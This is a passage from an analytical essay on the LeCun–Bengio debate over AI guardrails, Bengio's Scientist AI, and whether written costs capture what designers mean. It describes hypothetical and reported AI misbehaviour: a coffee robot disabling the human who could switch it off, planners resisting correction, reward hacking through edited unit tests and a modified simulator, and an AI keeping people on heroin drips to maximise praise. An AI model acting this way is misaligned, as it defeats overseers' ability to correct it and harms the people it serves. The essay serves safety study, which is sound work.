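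LeCun can draw some support from Bengio's later work. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may be unable to detect. On this diagnosis, a planner has a milder form of the problem than today's agents do, because its written cost is specified and people can read it. But they also cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal results of goal-directed optimization, whatever the final goal. A subgoal that the planner works out while running would not appear in the written cost.

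The danger depends on how capable the planner is. Bengio and colleagues list narrow knowledge, a small range of actions and a short planning horizon as ways to make an agent safer. The planners built so far have all three limits, mostly because the technology is immature. LeCun wants to build an agent that can plan a trip from New York to Paris at several levels of detail, and such an agent would lose much of that protection.

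### The parts of the Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative keeps a model of the world but does not use it to choose actions. In the formula for LeCun's planner, this would mean keeping Pred and deleting the arg min. The design has a way of preparing data, a Predictor, an Explainer and a layer of outer code. (Fornasiere and colleagues call the Predictor an "estimator" and the Explainer a "generator".)

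The text has to be prepared first because much of what people write is false or written for a purpose. In a step LawZero calls contextualization, software turns each text into a record of who claimed what. "Aisle 3 is clear" might become "at 9:10 the night supervisor wrote that aisle 3 was clear", which is true even if the supervisor was wrong. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven mathematical results are recorded as facts, in a separate notation. That notation can also express a hypothesis, such as that the aisle really was clear, and the Predictor then has to infer its probability. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor should learn more about the people who make them without treating the claims as true.

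A difficulty remains with subjects such as psychology, history and what people want, where there are few verified facts and the data consist almost entirely of claims. A question in the factual notation might then get the answer that a careful person would give, which is not always the true one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio's answer is that training should require the network to estimate the probability that a claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made the claim. Experiments will have to settle whether the notation keeps its meaning where the network has seen hardly any verified examples. This matters a lot because harm to people is one of these subjects. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues stated the requirements for contextualization but did not give a finished algorithm.

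The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. LawZero's example is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next piece of text. The target for the Predictor is the posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x), where Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

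P₀ stands for the prior beliefs and Dₙ for the n prepared observations. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power. To keep it honest, they require consequence invariance, which means that training never selects a predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world.

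A single pass through the Predictor is fast but can go wrong on unfamiliar questions. The Explainer helps by proposing other statements that bear on the answer. Suppose somebody asks whether a parcel will be late, and the Explainer proposes the hypothesis that the goods lift is out of order. The Predictor gives that hypothesis a probability of 30%. It puts the chance of a late parcel at 80% if the lift is out of order and 10% if it is working. The combined estimate is

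0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, or 31%.

The full system would average over a sample of such hypotheses, and could show them to the user as an explanation.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the system can tolerate an unreliable or even self-serving Explainer, as long as the Predictor judges its proposals neutrally. They compare this to checking a proof from somebody you don't trust, but the comparison is weaker when the evidence is uncertain. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the final answer would be the same whichever hypothesis the Explainer proposed. In practice they won't be, so the Explainer can improve an answer, but a biased Explainer could also shift it.

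The outer code, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, controls what leaves the system. Before it releases an answer, it gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of certain harms if the answer is released and if it is not. If the first probability exceeds the second by more than a set threshold, the user gets "noprediction" instead. The same check could block actions that a separate AI agent proposes. The design as a whole therefore contains a preference for avoiding harm, but that preference is in code that people can read and audit.

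The designers describe the harms in ordinary language. Bengio considers it essentially impossible to write a mathematical formula for harm when people and society are involved, which is a problem for the more ambitious items on LeCun's list of guardrails. He told 80,000 Hours that when a description of harm has several possible meanings, the Predictor's estimates should move away from 0 and 1, so the code will probably reject the request. This caution may also lead the system to reject many harmless requests.

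### From a predictor to an honest agent

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to building ever more capable agents. It would help scientists with research, check the actions of agents that others built anyway, and help develop even smarter AI safely. When Bengio launched LawZero that June, he cited evidence that leading models were developing deception, hacking and self-preservation. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero's models would give probabilities instead of definitive answers, and so have what Bengio called a "sense of humility".

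By 2026 his plan included agents. He told 80,000 Hours that he had focused a lot on predictors without goals and could have explained the idea better, since what the world is demanding and building is agents. He now regards the harm check as an early step toward an "agentic Scientist AI". For each action a, software would ask the Predictor how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. In simplified form, the agent would

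choose a to maximize Q(goal achieved | a), provided that Q(harm | a) stays below a limit.

This is a search over actions by their predicted outcomes, and it looks a lot like LeCun's planner with a hard guardrail. The main difference is that Bengio would get both numbers from a network trained to give honest probabilities, while LeCun combines a learned world model with a cost that designers write. Bengio would also train the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, so that the chooser does not learn to exploit the checker's errors.

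Once the system chooses actions, Bengio's own four steps apply to it again. He says the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety can be extended to the agent, but the formal argument he and his colleagues published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor. They note that the guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. The safe agent is still a research plan. Bengio also said in the interview that it would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, which LawZero cannot afford.

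Bengio has conceded from the start that people could misuse the predictor. The 2025 paper describes how somebody could turn it into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and then feeding back the result of each action. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed restricting access and limiting public users to factual questions. They would also forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The July 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse and harm from honest mistakes from its safety argument.

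In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio added that somebody could simply remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group is probably more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of it by accident, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent accidental loss of control. He therefore wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others.

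His public statements in the autumn of 2026 were more urgent. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In October he was one of about 225 researchers who signed an open letter on the recent break-ins by AI agents, according to Boursorama's *IA*. The signatories wrote that the incidents could be seen as an irresponsible failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice, and that more robust procedures could have prevented them. This is close to LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes. They recommended stronger containment, including disconnecting models with hacking abilities from the internet. Containment limits a system's affordances without changing its goals, and the signatories also called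 for better alignment.

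## What LeCun and Bengio have argued to each other in public

Bengio did not always see the danger as urgent. In 2019 he acted as a kind of moderator in a long Facebook argument between LeCun and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The thread contains early forms of much of what LeCun and Bengio now argue, and some replies are more direct than their later ones.

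### The coffee robot

The argument began when LeCun posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he wrote for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence alone does not produce that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. One commenter replied that the worry is about an AI's instrumental subgoals, such as resisting shutdown so it can keep making money on the stock market.

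Russell made the same point with a toy problem. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance that the human does so, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

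Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has brought the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. They would also keep a way to add new terms, to prevent bad behaviour they had not foreseen.
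4. Even the most intelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the rogue one, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

Zador added that pressing the button would not be the best plan if people might retaliate or had robots to protect them. Russell replied that it was the best plan in the problem he had defined. He was right, but he didn't address Zador's question of how closely that problem resembles the real world.

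LeCun objected on different grounds, comparing Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asking why anyone would leave the brakes out. Russell answered that companies build machines with the wrong objective all the time, such as social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun considered the story unremarkable, because engineers had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. Both readings fit the facts. Designers do make such mistakes and can fix them in a system that doesn't resist, but this case doesn't show what would happen if a system resisted correction.

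### What Bengio said in 2019

Bengio summed up the dispute as a question of whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He feared the answer was not clear, but added that "it also seems reasonable to think we will be able to in the future". He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun corrected other parts of the summary but did not comment on that figure.

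LeCun had argued that machines would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education influence a person only from outside. Bengio called these good points, and he hoped that machines could learn values, which might handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules do. But he thought it hard to deny that AI might one day be able to foil people's attempts to set its objective, "although probably not in the near future".

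LeCun replied that if people could build an AI that clever, they could build an equally powerful one to set its objectives. He compared the second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces fake data, such as pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that such learned judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps optimizing against it, the generator usually ends up producing one narrow type of output that the discriminator accepts. A learned judge of good behaviour could fail in the same way, by approving something that only looks good. This was Bengio's most specific technical objection to LeCun in the thread, and LeCun did not respond to it there.

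In the same comment, Bengio praised Russell's idea that an AI should estimate how uncertain it is about the consequences of its actions and avoid actions that might hurt people. The harm check in Bengio's Scientist AI works on a similar principle. But he sided with LeCun on the public debate, writing that both of them were trying to say that all this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media.

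Near the end, LeCun said everyone might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He suggested that the real disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell tried to explain how this could happen by arguing that a system that loses reward when people change its objective has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun replied that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives. He pointed to orangutans, which are not social animals and do not try to dominate others, although dominance would presumably be useful to them too.

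Bengio was more pessimistic in his last comment in the thread. He wrote that people's mistakes did limited, local damage while people were weak, but that more powerful agents can exploit a badly written objective more easily and do more harm with it, which leaves less time to react. He made a similar argument in his 2025 paper.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio's later account of his change of view fits the 2019 thread. In the 80,000 Hours interview of April 2026, Wiblin reminded him that *The New York Times* had once quoted him calling such worries "ridiculous". Bengio said he thought he had been talking about the Terminator scenario. He had known the arguments about loss of control for more than a decade, he said, and had read Russell's book in 2019, but had believed that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before the danger arrived. He also said he had been working to make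 AI smarter and had wanted to feel good about his work.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's estimate of the time left. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled realizing that progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He started to take the arguments seriously when he thought about his children's future. He told Wiblin that he then looked for someone to reassure him, but that talking to people who expected things to go well did not reassure him.

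Bengio changed his mind mostly about timing and urgency. He did not discover a new argument about subgoals, and his remark about wanting to feel good about his work is not evidence against LeCun. Wiblin made a similar point in the interview, saying that sceptics explain away safety researchers' views as the result of reading too much science fiction, and that he finds this unpersuasive.

### The Munk Debate

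On June 22, 2023, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

People who watched the debate recalled Bengio arguing that language models had improved faster than most researchers expected, leaving society less time to adapt. They also recalled him arguing that nobody can prepare for a risk without acknowledging it. They recalled LeCun and Mitchell replying that AI would probably help with other existential risks, and rejecting stories of a sudden runaway intelligence. Mitchell in particular dismissed the fear as speculation.

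*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell's side won by gaining about four percentage points, although a clear majority still supported the motion. A swing that small among ticket buyers is weak evidence of who was right. It is even weaker evidence about guardrails and subgoals, because a person could vote for the motion out of fear of terrorists with AI, or against it because they believed powerful AI was centuries away.

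### Bengio's written reply

In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio went through the objections he had heard in numerous debates, "including many with my friend Yann LeCun". He doesn't say which objections are LeCun's, but in several sections he answers points LeCun had made in 2019.

On safeguards, Bengio supposes that people give an AI a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which describes unacceptable behaviour only approximately. If the AI can easily achieve G under every reading of S, nothing goes wrong. But if satisfying both is hard, the AI has to search for a solution, and it is likely to find one that satisfies S as written but not as intended.

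Suppose the warehouse robot must clear a loading bay by noon without blocking the fire exit. On a quiet day it has plenty of floor space, but on a busy day it may stack the parcels just clear of the door, which the rule allows even though it leaves people no room to get out. A guardrail may therefore work well in ordinary tests and fail when the job gets difficult.

LeCun's other safeguard was to add new terms to the objective whenever problems appear. Bengio answers that governments keep patching laws after corporations find loopholes, but people may not get many chances to do the same with an AI smarter than the best legal team. He adds that engineers design only how today's AI learns, and that what it learns is too opaque for them to rule out hidden intentions. This last point applies less to LeCun's planner, but the argument about G and S applies fully.

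The essay also addresses the claim that good AIs would defeat bad ones. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that an attacker may have the advantage. A rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would have to find a cure. He was answering people who want everyone to have their own powerful AI, whereas LeCun had imagined a specialized machine with as much computing power as the rogue one. But equal computing power does not help much if a single attack is enough and finding a cure takes months.

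### Montreal and Delhi, 2026

LeCun and Bengio spoke on the same day in February 2026 at a workshop on world models at Mila, a Montreal AI institute. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), LeCun repeated his case against fine-tuning and claimed that hardwired constraints in a planner's cost function "cannot be circumvented". Bengio presented his predictor. When asked whether removing agency would limit what AI can do, he answered that developers could build agents on top of the predictor.

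In the panel that followed, Alessandro Lazaric, who was defending reinforcement learning, asked why a policy should generalize worse than a world model, since both learn from data. LeCun replied that a model of the world is much simpler than a function that gives the right action in every situation. Chess illustrates the difference, since its rules fit on a page but a table of the best move in every position would be impossibly large. Bengio agreed with LeCun and added that a system with a model can optimize at runtime to handle situations its policy was never trained on. He therefore accepts LeCun's engineering argument for search at inference time. The notes include no discussion of guardrails between them on the panel.

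Their sharpest exchange came later that month at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Bengio argued for predictors without goals, modeled on an idealized human scientist. LeCun replied, "I completely disagree with the whole premise" (quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). He doubted that a system without an objective could do anything useful. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. He said they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. His remedy was again objective-driven AI, which must, by construction, obey its guardrails.

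This reply guarantees less than it seems to. Even if a planner must obey every guardrail as written, Bengio's 2024 argument was about guardrails that do not quite express what their designers meant. LeCun's complaint about usefulness is also too broad as he put it, because a weather forecast can be useful even if neither the forecaster nor the software prefers one outcome. His complaint is stronger when applied to systems that act. Bengio's plan for an agentic Scientist AI, which he described to Wiblin two months after Delhi, narrows this part of the disagreement. In May, LeCun was still arguing that language models are intrinsically unsafe, on Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). The interview also covered his differences with Hinton and Bengio.

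### What remains between them

Nobody in the 2019 thread answered LeCun's point that the coffee robot loses its reason to survive once the coffee has arrived, which is a fair reply for jobs that end. LeCun did not answer Bengio's warning about learned judges. That warning is also a problem for Bengio, because his harm check is a learned judge.

LeCun and Bengio have mostly not answered each other's arguments about the burden of proof. In 2019 LeCun said that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". In a 2024 essay, Bengio demanded very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. If no design exists yet, LeCun can take that as a reason to wait and Bengio as a reason to worry, so they can agree on every fact about today's systems and still disagree about what to do.

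LeCun has also changed his views, though less than Bengio has. In 2019 he said that almost no AI system was autonomous, and that systems trained in advance had "no way to spontaneously deviate" from their original behaviour. He now calls language models intrinsically unsafe, though they are also trained in advance. He also said in 2019 that engineers would control machines by directly modifying their intrinsic objectives, but in his 2022 paper the intrinsic cost cannot be modified from outside. The two positions are compatible if designers can replace the cost in a new version and nobody else can change it. But then somebody has to take the old version out of service, which Russell's robot had a reason to prevent.

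## Can designers write costs that say what they mean?

If LeCun is right that a planner can choose only actions that score well on its cost, its behaviour is only as good as that cost, and people have to write it. Some terms are easy to write. A battery sensor gives the charge as a number, and one line of code can turn a low charge into a high cost. In Meta AI's account of the 2022 design, the intrinsic cost also covers damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints on its behaviour. Terms for submission and empathy, which are on LeCun's list of guardrails, are much harder to write.

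### Hunger is easier to code than kindness

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that this difficulty undermines LeCun's claim of control. Byrnes works full-time on how to write built-in drives for AI, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how powerful AI will work. He thinks LeCun's architecture might lead to AI that people can steer and that cares about them, but only if somebody first works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases about that.

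LeCun's simplest drives are hunger, pain and curiosity. Engineers could code at least the first two, but Byrnes argues that all three make an AI harder to control. A robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to prevent people from leaving it uncharged, perhaps by sweet-talking them. Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not solve the problem, because an AI may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the AI well would not be enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and they may repay kindness only while it suits them.

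Kindness therefore needs a cost term of its own. Since LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build one, Byrnes guesses at a method:

1. The robot records video as it moves around, perhaps at random.
2. Paid workers rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot has human company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain.
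3. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the robot.
4. They train a network to predict the score for any frame.
5. They freeze the network's weights and install it in the intrinsic cost.

Freezing the weights makes the cost immutable, as LeCun requires, but it also preserves any mistakes in what the network learned from the workers' ratings.

Byrnes gives an extreme example, not meant as a prediction, in which an AI straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips while they deliriously thank it again and again. This scene could get the highest possible scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and a score of zero for pain.

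A planner makes such errors more likely to matter, because it searches for whatever scores best. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people and starts editing its own. It finds that certain odd textures raise the score more than any real happy person does, and it plays the film on a loop. Likewise, if the critic, which forecasts future costs, badly underestimates the cost of some strange plan, a search for low-cost plans is likely to find that plan. Bengio gave LeCun a similar warning in 2019, that a generator can learn to exploit a learned judge.

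### Attempts to repair the design

Readers of the post suggested several fixes. One pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes the world model's compressed description of a scene as input, not the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help with unfamiliar scenes, but he thought it could make the workers' rating harder. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right score may depend on whether the description represents the physical feeling or the distress, and the workers can't easily find out which.

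He also noticed that the world model keeps learning while the cost stays fixed. For example, a collision guardrail might use a number in the robot's description of a scene that goes up when a person is close. If further training changes the description so that the number goes up near pallets instead, the guardrail will protect pallets instead of people.

One reader answered that the world model could change very slowly, or only between versions, so that the cost and people's understanding of the system could keep up. He suggested that the model's higher levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time. That could suit a robot in a single warehouse, but it would severely limit the agent LeCun wants, which corrects its world model whenever a plan goes wrong.

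Another suggestion was to learn about human feelings from large amounts of unlabelled video and then add a modest number of labelled examples. Byrnes replied that competent engineers would do this anyway and that it doesn't address the hard part. Such training should make the score more accurate on scenes like those in the video, but the planner can still search for scenes unlike them.

A more ambitious proposal changes the target, so that the cost reflects how people today, free from coercion and manipulation, would judge a future if they were properly informed about it. That should rule out the heroin drips. Byrnes accepted that the paper's wording is easy to improve on, but maintained that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost good enough to give strong reason to believe the AI would not want to kill people.

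In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov tried to repair H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's predictive network, by adding modules. His "Altruism Controller" would record how much a plan depends on altruistic terms in the cost and how much on self-serving ones, such as saving power. Saving power is a normal reason to choose one arm movement over another, but an odd reason to choose a whole day's plan in a building full of people. If the controller detected that self-serving terms had too much influence on a plan, it would make the agent plan again at a higher level or reset its configuration. Leventov also proposed extra critics to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics, psychology and physics.

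He admitted that the controller could fail and that the result would not be provably safe, though he said the same of most other approaches. A more basic problem is that the controller relies on the kind terms to measure kindness. In the heroin example, those terms account for nearly all of the plan's appeal, so the controller would not detect a problem. One reader objected to the extra critics on practical grounds, saying he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion of good philosophy or physics counted.

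None of this shows the task is impossible. Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, lines of simplified code. He thinks a cost that produces kindness probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but he doesn't think anyone knows what that code is.

### What happens to goods that the cost leaves out

Even if every term in a cost measured exactly what the designers intended, the cost could leave out something they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission does damage. In their model, people value several goods and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the goods, and it keeps raising its score on that proxy as far as it can.

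Suppose a planner divides 12 hours of robot work a day among four jobs: delivering parcels (a), restocking shelves (b), keeping the fire exits clear (c) and checking batteries for faults (d). The value of each job is the square root of the hours it gets, so a job's first hour is worth more than its fifth. The true value V and the proxy P are

V = √a + √b + √c + √d

P = √a + √b

where a + b + c + d = 12. The proxy leaves out the exits and the batteries.

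| Hours (a, b, c, d) | Proxy P | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.83 | 6.83 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

If the warehouse starts with 2 hours each on deliveries and restocking, the planner does some good at first, because those jobs were getting too little time. Once all four jobs have 3 hours each, moving more time to deliveries and restocking raises the proxy but lowers the true value. The planner continues until the exits and batteries get no time. It does this because those hours raise the proxy more elsewhere, which requires no hostility to fire safety.

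In the table, moving a small amount of time from an omitted job with x hours to a counted job with y hours always raises the proxy, by about 1/(2√y) per hour moved. The true value changes by about 1/(2√y) − 1/(2√x) per hour, so it falls whenever y is larger than x. As x approaches zero, the loss per hour moved grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum. That may be bearable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level one cares to name:

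- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This typically holds when each good brings diminishing returns or becomes steadily more expensive to increase.
- At least one omitted good can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

The warehouse example does not meet the second condition, because hours cannot go below zero and a job with no hours is worth zero. The true value therefore stops falling at 4.90. If the value of each job were the logarithm of its hours, the true value would fall without limit as the exits' share approached zero. A logarithm better fits things people cannot do without, such as breathable air.

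The theorem also assumes that all the goods compete for the same limited resources and that the robot can trade any of them away. A parcel robot that cannot affect the air supply cannot sacrifice it, even if its cost function omits it. So the result is more worrying for an agent with wide powers than for a warehouse robot.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their calculation, when the proxy counted any two of the four, the true value eventually fell below its starting level. The example is invented, but it resembles the case of clicks that Russell and LeCun argued about in 2019.

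One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted goods. If the exits and the batteries keep their 4 hours each, the planner has 4 hours left to divide between the other two jobs, and its best choice is to keep the original 2 hours for each. This does no harm, but it misses the better schedule of 3 hours for every job. Designers also have to know what the omitted goods are in order to protect them, or else restrict the robot's effects on almost everything.

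### Banning bad plans one at a time

A manager who sees the schedule in the last row of the table can ban it. But a ban doesn't change how the cost ranks the remaining plans, so the planner takes the best-scoring one left, which will often exploit the same omission. If a new rule requires at least 1 hour for the exits, the planner's best schedule becomes 5.5, 5.5, 1 and 0 hours. The true value rises from 4.90 to 5.69, but the batteries still get nothing. Adding a rule for the batteries raises the value to 6.47.

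Two rules therefore repair most of the damage when the proxy omits only two goods. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent with far more ways to go wrong. They accept that designers can usually patch an objective against any one failure once they identify it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

In their example, a superintelligent coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. If the operators banned changes to the thresholds and the simulator, an agent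 with the same objective might recalibrate the sensors to give lower readings.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe. In simplified notation,

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The bound divides D by p because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective must identify many. If p is 1 in 1,000 and D is 2.3 bits, the bound is only 2,300 bits, less than a page of text. For the coding agent, though, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

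LeCun's proposal to score every step does not avoid the result, because an outcome in this model can be a whole sequence of events. The assumption most open to question is that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. People who object to one blackout, for example, will object to most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that generalizing within groups is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. LeCun's best answer probably relies on such generalization, since a good learned description of the world could let one guardrail cover a huge number of situations. But the guardrail would then depend on that description, so Byrnes's objection would apply again.

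Coding agents already exploit gaps in written objectives on a small scale. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on agents that modify unit tests, the short programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. These tests are especially relevant to LeCun's case because people can read and edit them, as they could a planner's cost. But the agents are learned policies, and Marklund and colleagues give no rate for the behaviour. They also note that most documented cases of "reward hacking", or scoring well by exploiting a flawed objective, have been benign.

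Hard constraints can do better than a ban on one plan. If a robot may never move faster than walking pace, no plan can justify a higher speed, and the limit reduces the harm even from collisions nobody foresaw. But a constraint works only for states that designers can name and the world model can recognize. A robot's own speed is easy to name and recognize. Designers can also name a person lying on the floor, but the model may not recognize one under a blanket. The model might correctly predict that staff will start avoiding an aisle, but no constraint will prevent this if the designers never thought of it.

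*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a blog post, suggests checking each plan's predicted states for catastrophes before the agent acts. LeCun's design has the advantage of producing explicit plans that can be checked this way, but the checker still has to recognize a catastrophe from the world model's description of those states.

### Aircraft and laws

LeCun proposes refining incomplete costs through testing, as engineers did with aircraft. Tests in a trial warehouse would probably reveal that a cost ignores fire exits, and the engineers would add a term for them.

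Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory gives this approach some support. They prove that if people replace the proxy at regular intervals, the true value improves steadily under certain conditions. Each new proxy must include the goods that matter most at the time, and the world must change slowly compared with the time people take to react. The robot must also not waste resources or hinder the change of proxy. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off immediately is the only option that is safe in the worst case.

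The warehouse example illustrates the speed condition. Suppose the planner moves one more hour into deliveries and one more into restocking each week. Managers who review the results weekly see the true value fall back to where it started in the second week. Managers who wait four weeks find no hours left for the exits and batteries. Staff can still clear cluttered exits, but a better cost comes too late if a faulty battery has already burned down the warehouse.

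Revision therefore works when errors show up before the damage is irreversible. Aviation mostly meets this condition because engineers can ground and repair other aircraft after even a terrible crash. Revision also requires the system to accept the change, and a capable planner, unlike an aircraft, might have a reason to resist it.

Testing also gets expensive. The blog post on LeCun's safety implications compares his agent to a self-driving car. Engineers can understand each part of the car, but checking how the parts behave together on varied roads takes enormous testing. The post cites a rule of thumb from computer systems that each extra nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.999% would cost 1,000 times as much. The post's author suspects that the cost may rise even faster for AI.

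Byrnes objects to leaving the problem until later. He anticipates the reply that LeCun's paper is only a vision and that every part of it needs more work. But if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, he argues, nobody would treat its concern for people as one detail among many. Researchers who solve everything else first could end up knowing how to build capable, callous AI but not how to make it kind. LeCun's present planners, which push blocks toward a target, are far less capable than that. The argument is a good reason to start work on costs early, but it does not show that today's experiments are dangerous.

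LeCun can also cite law as a precedent, because fines and prison sentences attach a cost to behaviour. Societies function even though their laws have many gaps, so an imperfect cost may still be useful.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to translate their goals into rules that somebody can apply, and much gets lost. Bengio uses the same comparison to show how hard it is to close loopholes. But people usually fill the gaps in a contract sensibly. A cleaner whose contract doesn't mention fire exits will rarely pile boxes in front of one, because the cleaner knows what exits are for and doesn't want anyone to burn. In a dispute, a court can consider what the contract was meant to achieve.

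LeCun's planner has no such background unless its designers build it in. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it stands for, so for the system the proxy is the objective. That may underestimate what a capable system could know, since a good world model might well predict that managers would object to blocked exits. But in LeCun's design, the prediction would affect the plan only if some term in the cost referred to the managers' objections. That term would need a learned model of what people object to, and the planner's search would favour plans whose faults that model failed to detect.

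## Does a cost-minimizing planner come to avoid being switched off?

Designers can correct a bad cost function only if they can stop the planner that is using it. Bengio expects a capable planner to resist being stopped. LeCun thinks it would resist only if someone gave it a drive to survive or dominate. If the cost function is simple enough, we can calculate whether the planner would avoid being switched off.

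### A robot with a stop button

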